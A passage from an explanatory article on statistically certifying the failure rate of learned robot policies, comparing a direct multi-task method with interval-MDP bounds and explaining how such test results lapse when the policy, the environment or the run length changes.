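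A tester who cares only about the next run in a new building can use a simpler method. The robot makes one run in each of 59 randomly chosen buildings. If no run fails, the failure rate for such a run is at most 5%, with 95% confidence. Further runs in the same buildings do not count towards the 59, because runs on the same floor are not independent.

In their multi-task study, Schnitzer and colleagues compare their direct method with an earlier one, by three of the same authors, that builds interval MDPs. The test environment is a grid world where the agent must cross one of two slippery bridges, and the chance of slipping varies from task to task. With the same tasks and runs, the direct method gave consistently tighter guarantees. On a larger grid, the interval guarantees became much more cautious, while the direct ones stayed about as close to the measured success rates as before. The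 interval method has to divide its permitted error among more transitions as the grid grows, which the direct method doesn't need to do.

The direct method also works where nobody can list the states. Schnitzer and colleagues tested it on two simulated walking robots and on a navigation task with a lidar sensor, and its guarantees held in all cases when checked against ten million runs per environment. None of these experiments included a hazard that was missing from the interval model, so the argument that the method covers unnamed hazards is based on the mathematics of counting failures.

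### How a test result expires

A test result applies only to the frozen policy that was tested. If 59 clean runs took the detour and the robot later learns to prefer the 20-step route, those runs provide no evidence about the pit. A robot that keeps learning would need a new test after every update that changes its behaviour. With an interval MDP, the tester can evaluate a new policy without new data if the model's list of outcomes is complete.

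Choosing among policies also weakens the result. A policy with a failure rate of just over 5% completes 59 clean runs about 5% of the time. If a designer tests ten such policies and keeps any that pass, the chance of keeping at least one is 39%. Requiring 104 clean runs from each policy keeps that chance below 5%, by the union bound.

Changes in the environment can be harder to notice. If the floor becomes wet on 30% of passes instead of 10%, the risk on the 20-step route rises from 9.5% to 26%, but the policy and its certificate look the same. Schnitzer and colleagues leave transfer from simulation to the real world for future work, because real tasks may not come from the distribution that produced the tests.

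Tests of 20 steps also don't put an upper limit on the risk of a 40-step route, because a robot that survives 20 steps may fall on the 21st. The multi-task method can extend results from short runs to runs of unlimited length only if the measured performance cannot get worse as a run continues. That condition holds if the test measures whether the robot has ever reached the goal, but not if it measures whether the robot has avoided falling, since it could still fall later.
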